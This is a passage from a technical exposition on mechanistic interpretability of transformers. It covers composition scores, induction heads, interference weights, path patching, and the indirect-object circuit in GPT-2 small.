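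Elhage and colleagues wanted to know which first-layer heads feed which second-layer heads in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Since single virtual weights between heads depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, they measured the size of the whole matrix with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For K-composition, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}.$$

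The score for Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and the score for V-composition uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. Dividing by the two separate norms keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the first head writes in only one direction and the second reads in only one, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions. For example, a first head that writes along (1, 2, 0) scores 1 with a second head that reads along (0.5, 1, 0), and 0 with one that reads along (2, −1, 0).

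Unrelated matrices score slightly above 0 because random directions overlap a little. In a stream 768 numbers wide, they score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score of random matrices with the same shapes. They then found K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, but no significant Q- or V-composition, and concluded that most heads worked alone.

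### How an induction head works

The first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token. The second-layer heads it feeds are induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains "green tea" and later "green" again, these heads raise the probability that "tea" comes next.

1. At "tea", the first-layer head attends one position back and adds information about "green" to the stream.
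2. At the second "green", the induction head forms its query from the current token.
3. The induction head's key matrix reads what the first-layer head wrote, so the key at "tea" contains information about "green" and matches the query.
4. The induction head attends to "tea", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "tea" as the next token.

If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has little effect. The method does not depend on which words usually follow each other. When Elhage and colleagues ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

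### Testing for copying and matching

The explanation also predicts something about the stored matrices. Step 3 needs a matrix that gives a high score when two tokens are the same, and step 4 needs one that makes each token raise its own logit. In the notation of the path expansion, these matrices are

$$W_E^\top W_{QK}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_UW_{OV}^{h_2}W_E .$$

Elhage and colleagues tested both with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. In an OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. For example, if two tokens each raise their own logit by 2 and the other's by 1, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex numbers.

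By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. In the two-layer model, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices. Elhage and colleagues considered whether the second result was circular, since they had chosen these heads for their high K-composition. However, the K-composition score is based on norms, which have no sign, so a high score was equally compatible with negative eigenvalues, and those would have counted against the explanation.

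Positive eigenvalues are still not proof of copying. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1 & -3\\ 2 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first token lowers its own logit by 1. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so positive ones establish copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues also found heads in slightly larger models that seemed to copy gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is a kind of copying that a token-by-token definition would miss.

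### A bug that hid other connections

The first published composition scores were wrong. Eigenvalues have a convenient property: the products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero ones. In a head with 64-number values, one can therefore get the eigenvalues of an OV table with billions of entries from a matrix of 64 by 64. The software that Elhage and colleagues had written applied a similar shortcut to the Frobenius norm, which does depend on the order. For example, if

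$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

then $AB$ has a norm of 1 and $BA$ a norm of 0.

The mistaken formula measured how much an induction head builds its query from the part of the stream that the previous-token head writes to. Induction heads score highly on this measure, but other kinds of composition do not. The corrected diagram keeps the K-composition with the previous-token head but adds other connections. For example, two of the induction heads also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

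The bug affected only this diagram, so the eigenvalue results still hold. However, it made the wiring look sparser than it was. The test on random tokens could not have revealed this error, because the mechanism that the test confirmed was real.

Even correct weights can mislead when read one at a time. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero for a useful connection because another head already provides it. Entries in the QK table are also not comparable between different attending tokens. The researchers liken understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the method is clear but there are far too many numbers to keep in mind.

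### Interference between features

In models with MLPs, the natural endpoints for virtual weights are features. Because features in superposition overlap, some pairs have non-zero virtual weights that the model's task does not require, called interference weights.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied them in the small networks that researchers had used to demonstrate superposition. If $W$ is the matrix that compresses the features, the virtual weights from input features to output features are

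$$U = W^\top W .$$

They treated this as a circuit whose correct wiring is known, with each feature connected only to itself, at a weight of 1. Their first network passed 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature present 2 per cent of the time. Of the 10,000 entries in $U$, the task requires only the 100 on the diagonal. In a matrix of rank 20, the other entries cannot all be zero while those 100 equal 1.

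There are at least two ways to define interference. Under the first definition, it is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value in a larger model without the bottleneck. Under the second, a weight is real if deleting it increases the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose a weight should be 1 but is 1.3. The first definition splits it into a real part of 1 and an interference part of 0.3, while the second counts the whole weight as real if deleting it increases the loss. The two can also disagree completely. A weight of −0.2 that should be 0 is pure interference under the first definition, but if it happens to offset errors from other weights, deleting it increases the loss, so it is real under the second.

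Olah and colleagues trained the same network twice from different random starting points. The weights that the task requires were clearly positive both times, but an interference weight in one network did not predict the corresponding weight in the other. They had seen a similar pattern in the weights between features and logits in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer language model. This suggests that real models also contain interference weights, but it does not show which weights they are.

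In this first network, one could remove most of the interference by ignoring small weights. Real features do not always allow this. *Towards Monosemanticity* had found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, whose apparently real and spurious weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second network to approximate a more complicated circuit,

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+v),$$

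where $A$ is a sparse matrix of connections among 128 features, arranged in eight separate blocks. The network had to pass everything through 16 dimensions. Real and interference weights now overlapped, so no cut-off by size could separate them. Olah and colleagues could not find a version in which all the realistic patterns they wanted survived training to convergence, and they asked readers to treat the whole note as preliminary.

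A further experiment gives one reason why interference weights can be large. Olah and colleagues divided the features into two sets of 100, where features from different sets never appeared together. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within them, and some were very large and negative. These large negative weights do no damage because they have an effect only when the sending feature is present. The receiving feature is then absent, and ReLU removes the negative contribution.

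### Features that never meet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues had already encountered the same problem in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which examined Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They computed virtual weights between the features of transcoders, which are trained substitutes for MLP blocks. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) report in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that many of these weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A map of the weights would therefore include connections that were never used in the text the researchers examined.

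Ameisen and colleagues adjusted the virtual weights for how often the features were active together. Their target-weighted score multiplies each virtual weight by the sender's average activation, counting tokens more heavily when the receiver is more active on them. If the sender's activation is 1 on half of the tokens where the receiver is active and 0 on the other half, the score is half the virtual weight, assuming the receiver is equally active on all of those tokens. If the two features are never active together, the score is zero.

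The result now depends on the chosen collection of texts as well as the stored matrices. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Insights* that the adjusted weights often differ substantially from the raw ones. At this stage, interference was only the suggested explanation for the unused weights. Nobody had yet shown that any particular weight in a trained transformer had no effect on the loss or increased it. For the same reason, the researchers concentrated on attribution graphs, which trace the active features on one prompt at a time.

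### A language model with 331 million virtual weights

To get this evidence, Turner and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model small enough to measure directly. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, and a residual stream of 256 numbers. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context length of 1,024 tokens. They left out normalization and biases so that each path would be a fixed product of matrices. The model has about 2.9 million parameters and was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code from Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection.

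They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and carried its remaining error along as a fixed correction. They then multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. The inputs number 5,120, one for each token in the vocabulary and one for each position. The six kinds of virtual weight follow from these sizes:

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
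|---|---:|
| Input directly to logit | 20,971,520 |
| Feature to logit | 16,777,216 |
| Input through an attention head to logit | 83,886,080 |
| Input directly to feature | 20,971,520 |
| Input through an attention head to feature | 83,886,080 |
| Input to input, for attention scores | 104,857,600 |
| Total | 331,350,016 |

The expanded model computes the same function as the original, with more than 100 times as many weights as the original has parameters.

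### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues made two measurements of each weight. Effectiveness is the size of its influence on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. If $a$ lists the weight's contributions to all the logits and $p$ the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token, then

$$\text{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens of text. This approximates how far the predicted probabilities would shift without the weight. For a weight $w$ that leads from a sender with activation $s$ straight to the logit of token $j$, the formula reduces to

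$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero whenever the model already assigns token $j$ a very low probability. Suppose a weight of 2 leads to a token with a probability of 0.001, and a weight of 1 leads to a token with a probability of 0.3. Whenever the sender's activation is 1, the first weight contributes about 0.002 to its effectiveness and the second about 0.105, so the smaller weight is about 50 times as effective.

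Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when someone removes the weight. A positive value means that the model predicts better with it. For weights leading straight to a logit, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big)+sw\,\mathbf 1_{j=t}\big],$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next and $\mathbf 1_{j=t}$ is 1 if that token is $j$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, removing the weight of 1 lowers the loss by about 0.21 when its target is not the next token, and raises it by about 0.79 when it is. The weight is therefore helpful if its target comes next more than about 21 per cent of the time. A weight whose target never comes next can only do harm.

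For connections that end at a feature, Turner and colleagues recalculated the feature's activation without the weight, so that they also counted inhibitory weights that keep a feature switched off. They estimated effectiveness for every weight from about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness took too much computation to measure for every weight, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and estimating its average takes a great deal of text. They therefore measured helpfulness only for selected examples and random samples, using a billion tokens for the random samples.

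### What the largest weights do

The best example of interference comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appeared in capitals in the training data. The model should follow "IN" with "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight is therefore harmful whenever it has any effect. The damage is small because other paths make "utions" so improbable that the weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

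This weight runs from a token to a logit, so it cannot be an artefact of a badly trained transcoder. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the leading continuations and "E" rose to second, behind "T". The leading continuations were now all in capitals and could plausibly follow "IN".

Other large weights were useful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to Chinese punctuation and to pieces of Chinese characters, and removing them made predictions worse. But for a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights led to Arabic-script tokens and were either ineffective or harmful. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

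In one case, a feature's largest positive weights were a poor guide to how it works. The feature is active on newlines in repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but they don't show that it detects certain places in a document, because the same positions also affect it through the attention heads and the two effects almost cancel. The direct weight from the newline token is small, and the weights that matter most are the strongly negative ones from other whitespace tokens. In the right kind of code, the attention heads excite the feature on both newlines and other whitespace, and the negative weights then keep it off on everything except newlines.

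In the full set too, Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights across the whole range of virtual weight sizes. Effectiveness was a better guide to helpfulness than size was. Among 1,111 sampled weights, the least effective had helpfulness near zero, the moderately effective were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each of the six kinds of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

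A wiring diagram of the largest virtual weights would contain some real mechanisms, some connections that never matter and some that make predictions worse. It would also omit small weights that the model depends on. In a Sherringtonian explanation, a connection's strength predicts its effect. The diagram would fall short of this because a virtual weight does not show whether the sender is ever active at the right moment.

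### How sparse is the filtered diagram?

Removing ineffective weights simplifies the diagram, but not enough to make it readable. The trained model's loss was 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms), compared with 8.32 for guessing every token with equal probability. Turner and colleagues could delete the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights while raising the loss by about 0.01 nats, and 85 per cent while raising it by about 0.07. Deleting 85 per cent still left about 50 million weights. When they kept only 1 per cent, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, performance was much worse.

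A better filter might not change this much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimated that 2.43 per cent of the weights account for 90 per cent of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6 per cent account for 99 per cent. The smaller group still contains about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

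They suspect the problem is the choice of endpoints. If the computation works with categories such as languages or parts of speech, a single connection between two categories appears as thousands of connections between tokens. This is plausible, but no one has yet found endpoints that make this model's diagram sparse.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to ordinary language models. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and in the toy networks of Olah and colleagues, longer training changed the pattern of interference. A fully trained model of the same size might contain a different share of harmful weights. Nobody can repeat the full measurement in large models, because there are too many pairs of features. Olah and colleagues mention dictionaries with tens of millions of features, and even ten million features form 100 trillion ordered pairs.

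### Filtering weights together

Testing the helpfulness of one weight at a time can give the wrong answer about a group. Suppose two weights always have equal and opposite effects on the same output. Removing either one leaves the other's effect uncancelled and raises the loss, so both count as helpful, but removing both changes nothing.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks weights by how well they work together. The method learns a score for every weight. At each training step, it draws a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring weights near full strength and fades out the rest. It then adjusts the scores to reduce the resulting loss. Because $k$ keeps changing, the method produces a single ranking that should work at every level of sparsity, with each smaller selection contained in the larger ones.

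Arora and colleagues tested it on a version of the second toy network described above, with 16 dimensions and 128 features, and therefore 128 × 128 = 16,384 virtual weights. In the circuit the network had to imitate, each of the 2,048 possible connections within the eight blocks existed with a probability of 0.1, so about 205 of the 16,384 weights should have been non-zero. To reproduce the original patterns reliably, they had to fix the matrix that compresses the features and train only the matrix that recovers them. They trained each attribution method for 3,000 steps on one example at a time.

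Arora and colleagues compared the rankings with four simpler ones: the size of the virtual weight, two scores that multiply that size by average activity, and how often the two features were active together. Their method and an existing gradient-based one both did far better than all four. With only the highest-ranked weights kept, one version of the Matryoshka method reached a lower loss than the complete network. This is direct evidence that the discarded weights were harmful as a group, and that a filter can find them without testing each one.

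The gradient method, though, was the best at recovering the connections of the original circuit, so the weights that give the lowest loss are evidently not quite the same as the true wiring. Because the two definitions of interference disagree, a researcher has to decide which one a diagram should follow. The test on interference weights also used only the toy network. On the one-layer language model, the method would have to learn 331 million scores.

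### Comparing weights with activity on prompts

Some features in larger models may still be readable from their weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues looked for such features with WeightLens, a method that assumes a virtual weight is meaningful only if it is far larger than others of its kind. They applied it to transcoders for GPT-2 small and two larger open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.

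WeightLens first compares a feature's input direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. It keeps tokens whose score is more than 4 standard deviations above the mean in GPT-2, or 4.5 in the other two models. It then takes the virtual weights from features in earlier layers, keeps those beyond 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens already assigned to those features. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token and discards any that don't activate the feature.

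That last step is necessary because, with so many features, some can pass a threshold of 3 standard deviations by chance. If interference weights follow a normal distribution, as the virtual weights in the model of Turner and colleagues roughly did, about 22 of every 16,000 features in an earlier layer would pass this way. The "utions" example also shows that even the largest weight can be spurious.

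Golimblevskaia and colleagues also compared the strongest weight-based connections with those in attribution graphs for prompts that activate the feature. Many matched, but they found that others did not hold across contexts. The single-token check gives a more definite measure of how informative the weights are. WeightLens found a description that passed this check for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma and 25.4 per cent in Llama.

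A language model graded the weight-based descriptions of about 250 features per layer in Gemma against descriptions based on the texts that activate each feature most. The weight-based descriptions were about as good or better overall. They were usually clearer, and the features responded more reliably to inputs that fit them, but they scored lower on purity, which measures whether a feature is active only on inputs that fit its description. A feature that WeightLens links to a particular word may therefore also respond to patterns that its direct token weights do not reveal.

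In Gemma and Llama, WeightLens could describe many token-specific features in the early layers, few in the middle layers, and somewhat more in the later ones. Most features in Gemma's layer 12 depended heavily on context, and their weights revealed little about what they did. GPT-2 showed no drop in the middle layers, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the way Gemma and Llama encode position, which adds further nonlinear steps, may be partly responsible for the drop in those models. Descriptions based on activating texts were also poor for the features that WeightLens could not describe, so some of the difficulty probably lies in the features themselves.

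## Evidence from interventions on chosen paths

A large virtual weight may connect features that are never active together, so researchers cannot tell from the weights alone which connections a model uses on a given text. They can find out by blocking a connection while the model runs and measuring how the output changes. No stored parameter belongs to only one connection, so they have to alter activations rather than parameters, usually by saving activations in one run and inserting them in another.

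### Measuring paths by length

Elhage and colleagues used saved activations to check a conclusion they had drawn from the weights of their two-layer attention-only model. The composition scores suggested that virtual heads, in which one head's output passes through the values of another, were individually unimportant. Many small contributions could still add up, so they measured all paths of the same length together. For a two-layer model, this takes four runs on the same text:

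1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Only the direct path from the embedding now reaches the logits.
3. Run it with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in step 2. The heads that produced them read nothing but embeddings, so the logits now include the direct path and every path through one head. Save the heads' new outputs.
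4. Run it again with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in step 3. In that step, the second-layer heads read a stream that contained the first layer's output, so the logits now include the paths through two heads as well.

The fall in loss from one run to the next is the contribution of paths of the length that the later run adds. For example, if the losses in steps 2, 3 and 4 were 7, 4 and 3.9, paths through a single head would reduce the loss by 3 and virtual heads would reduce it by 0.1. The method takes little compute because it never handles paths one at a time. An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads has about $2.3\times 10^{13}$ paths but would need only 14 runs.

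In the two-layer model, virtual heads had only a small effect even as a group. Elhage and colleagues concluded that efforts to understand such a model should focus on the direct path and individual heads, especially those in the second layer. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

The result does not measure the effect of Q- and K-composition, because every run after the first uses the attention patterns of the complete model. In step 3, an induction head still attends to the right token, even though finding that token in step 1 required the previous-token head. The procedure therefore counts induction as the effect of a path through one head. Elhage and colleagues noted that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- or K-composition instead.

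### Patching a component and patching an edge

To test a particular connection, researchers usually compare two prompts that differ in one important detail. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes activation patching as running the model on a corrupted prompt, replacing one activation with its value from the clean prompt, and measuring how the output changes. Researchers can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run. Either way, the replacement reaches every later component that reads from the residual stream.

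Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to restrict the change to chosen receivers. The sender is an attention head. The receiver is the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the final state of the stream, which determines the logits. The method needs four runs:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
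2. Run it on the clean prompt and save those activations too.
3. Run it on the clean prompt with every head held at its clean output, except the sender, which gets its corrupted output. Recompute the MLPs and the normalization, and record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more, with the receiver's input set to the recorded value. Recompute everything after the receiver, and compare the result with the model's normal output.

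Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks any route from the sender to the receiver through another head. This matters in the three-component example, where a middle component cancels the sender's signal. Suppose the sender's activation is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the sender everywhere reduces its direct contribution to the receiver from 2.5 to 0, but it also changes the middle component's contribution from −2.5 to 0. The receiver's total input stays at 0, so the patch has no effect.

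If the researcher patches only the direct edge, the middle component keeps its clean output and the receiver gets 0 − 2.5 = −2.5. The edge therefore has an effect of 2.5 per unit of the sender's activation, which equals the virtual weight. Both results are correct because the component patch measures the sender's total effect and the edge patch measures only its direct effect.

Wang and colleagues' version of the method would find the direct edge only if the middle component were an attention head. They recomputed the MLPs in step 3, so the patch would change the output of a middle MLP, and the measured effect would again be 0. Their "direct effect" between two heads can therefore include indirect paths through any MLP between them.

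Without such detours, and before normalization, the change in the receiver's input is

$$W_I W_O\,(a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $a$ lists the sender's activations. The virtual weights in this product stay the same for all prompts, but the difference in activity does not. Path patching therefore supplies what the weights lack, which is evidence that the sender is active at the right moment. In exchange, the result applies only to the prompts in the experiment.

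### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For the corrupted prompts, they used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice and nothing indicated which should come next.

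Their metric was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. This comparison ignores every other word the model might predict, and the right name had an average probability of only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model and task. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, which is only part of predicting the next word.

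Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. With the logits as the receiver, patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply reduced the logit difference. These heads, called name movers, attend from the end of the prompt to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to. The researchers then made the name movers' queries the receiver, found the heads that affected those queries, and repeated the process. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from 0.

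| Class | Heads | Function | Receiver used to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output | Logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logits of the names they attend to | Logits |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from "John", the subject | Name movers' queries |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before | S-inhibition values and keys |
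| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by a different route | S-inhibition values and keys |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the token after the first "John" | Induction heads' keys |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names once the name movers are gone | Logits, after removing the name movers |

One path through the circuit begins at the first "John". At the next token, "went", a previous-token head writes to the residual stream that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", an induction head uses this information through its keys to attend to "went", and writes a signal about the position of the first "John". At the end of the prompt, an S-inhibition head attends to the second "John" and reads the signal through its values. The name movers read the S-inhibition head's output through their queries, and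 so attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

This path uses K-, V- and Q-composition in turn. It affects the logits only by changing the name movers' attention patterns. The procedure for measuring paths by length keeps those patterns fixed, so it would miss this path. Wang and colleagues tested the path one edge at a time rather than as a whole.

They also investigated what the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers. The signal could identify the name to avoid, or the position to avoid, or both. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which one kind of information was wrong. With the position inverted, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". With the position correct but the name unrelated, it was still 2.45. A simple formula fitted all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7 per cent of the normal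 logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t .$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is correct, unrelated or inverted. The equation gives the sign and size of the effect, which is close to what a Sherringtonian explanation requires of a connection. However, the two coefficients come from measurements on prompts, not from the virtual weights.

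### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To check the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over the corrupted prompts. The remaining heads produced a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit's faithfulness was 87 per cent.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. If a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to give the right answer, a researcher who finds only one will still measure perfect faithfulness. The completeness test therefore removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and checks that the two still behave similarly. In this example, removing the heads in the known circuit leaves the researcher's circuit empty while the full model still works, so the circuit fails the test.

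The circuit passed this test when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or one class at a time, but failed when they searched for the most damaging combinations. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The combinations that produced large gaps usually mixed heads from several classes in ways the researchers could not interpret.

Minimality requires that removing any head in the circuit changes the logit difference, at least after some other heads have been removed. All 26 heads met this criterion, although removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

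A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, came within 0.1 of the full model, so it was more faithful than the circuit of 26. But it did worse on completeness when the researchers removed heads at random or by class, which is a good reason not to rank circuits by faithfulness alone.

All these tests remove whole heads rather than individual connections. When the 26 heads run without the others, every connection among them stays in place, including any that the published diagram omits. The figures therefore support the choice of heads more than the choice of connections. The main evidence for the connections comes from the separate path patches. The MLPs also stay in place throughout. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first layer reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the circuit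 depends on MLPs whose function Wang and colleagues did not explain.

The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a failure. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, then mentioning the right name, "Mary", a second time should cause errors. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. Adding a sentence that mentioned "John" instead gave only 0.4 per cent, so the errors were not caused simply by adding a sentence. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

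### Later work on the same circuit

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family, and found all its components, though one head behaved differently. Wang and colleagues had suggested that the negative name movers, which attend to all the names, protect the model from overconfident mistakes. In GPT-2 medium, the one active negative head attends only to the second mention of the subject and makes that name less likely. It had a larger effect on the logit difference than any other head.

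Merullo and colleagues then tried a task with different grammar, in which the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. Of the most important 2 per cent of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (about 78 per cent) were the same. This figure depends on the cut-off, and they said they had no exact way to measure overlap. The main difference was that the colour task used heads that direct the name movers towards the right answer, whereas the name task used the S-inhibition heads to direct them away from a wrong one.

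The S-inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and gave no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to behave as they do in the name task. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and the later heads changed as the name circuit predicted. This is some of the best evidence that a path patch can reveal a lasting connection, because the researchers had found the link between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers on one set of prompts, and it then predicted the result of an intervention on very different prompts.

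*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) retraced the connections in GPT-2 by another method. It breaks a head's attention score into a few terms and links the head to the earlier heads that contribute to them. Each edge is by construction a direct effect on an attention score, but that doesn't guarantee an effect on the model's answer. Interventions showed that the edges generally did affect the model's ability to choose the right name. An edge can consist of a few directions in the residual stream rather than a head's entire output.

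### Testing a set of paths

Patching one edge shows whether that edge matters, but not whether a set of edges is enough to explain a behaviour. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, by Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, describes a way to test this. A hypothesis is a set of paths proposed to explain the behaviour. The researcher gives these paths the original input $x_r$ and every other path a different input $x_c$. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

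The hypothesis can be more specific than a list of components. In a network of two residual blocks, for example, it can include the path from the first block to the second and exclude the path from the first block straight to the output. If $G$ is the original model, $G_H$ is the model with the excluded paths patched, and $\delta$ measures the difference between two outputs, the average unexplained effect is

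$$\mathrm{AUE}(H)=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\,G_H(x_r,x_c)\big)\big].$$

The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this average to the effect of patching every path. Errors in opposite directions cannot cancel, because each difference is measured before averaging. They can cancel in the faithfulness test of Wang and colleagues, which compares average logit differences. For example, if the full model has a logit difference of 3 on two prompts and a circuit has 5 on one and 1 on the other, both average 3, although the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt.

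Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied their test to induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They counted a hypothesis as explaining 0 per cent if it did no better than patching every path through the two induction heads. The textbook account, in which these heads get their keys from a previous-token head and their queries and values straight from the embeddings, explained only 28.2 per cent. They improved it in three steps:

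- Some first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and so pass on the current token as well. Including these paths raised the proportion to 48.6 per cent.
- Another first-layer head attends to several recent tokens, which lets the induction heads match longer sequences. Allowing for a window of three tokens raised it to 55.2 per cent.
- One of the two induction heads also copies words that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Adding the paths for this raised it to 73.5 per cent.

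The textbook account looked convincing when Elhage and colleagues checked it against the weights and on random tokens. The mechanism is real, so the low figure does not refute the account, but these heads do much more on ordinary text. The second step also matches a connection in the corrected composition scores of the original two-layer model, so weight analysis and interventions gave consistent evidence for it across two separately trained models.

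Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small continues phrases such as "The organization estimates that 50-", where the next token is usually a larger number. With all the MLPs left intact, two attention heads explained 72.8 per cent of the effect, and eight of the model's 144 heads explained 98 per cent. This supports the idea that only a small part of the connections the architecture permits matters for a given behaviour, at least when the behaviour is this narrow.

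A high score still shows only that the paths are sufficient. Suppose five identical heads each produce an answer and the model outputs the majority answer. Any three of them will explain 100 per cent, and the test will not reveal the other two. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore warn against reading the score as a measure of completeness. The score also applies only to the texts in the experiment.

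### Does an effect show a connection?

The result of a patch depends heavily on the corrupted prompt. If the sender behaves the same way on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, however strong the connection. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show this with two heads that seem to help GPT-2 small recognise that the text before the hyphen is a number. Normally, the model continues with another number 88.1 per cent of the time. When they corrupted the input to one of these heads with random noise, the figure fell to 82.5 per cent. When they used a different number instead, it was 88.0 per cent, so the head matters for predicting that a number comes next but not for predicting which number.

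The effect of a path patch depends on the pair of prompts used. Proponents of the method regard this as an advantage, because a well-chosen pair isolates one question. That is reasonable as long as the researcher reports both the effect and the prompts. But the dependence also means that a path patch, unlike a virtual weight, cannot give a connection a single strength, and that finding no effect is weak evidence of no connection.

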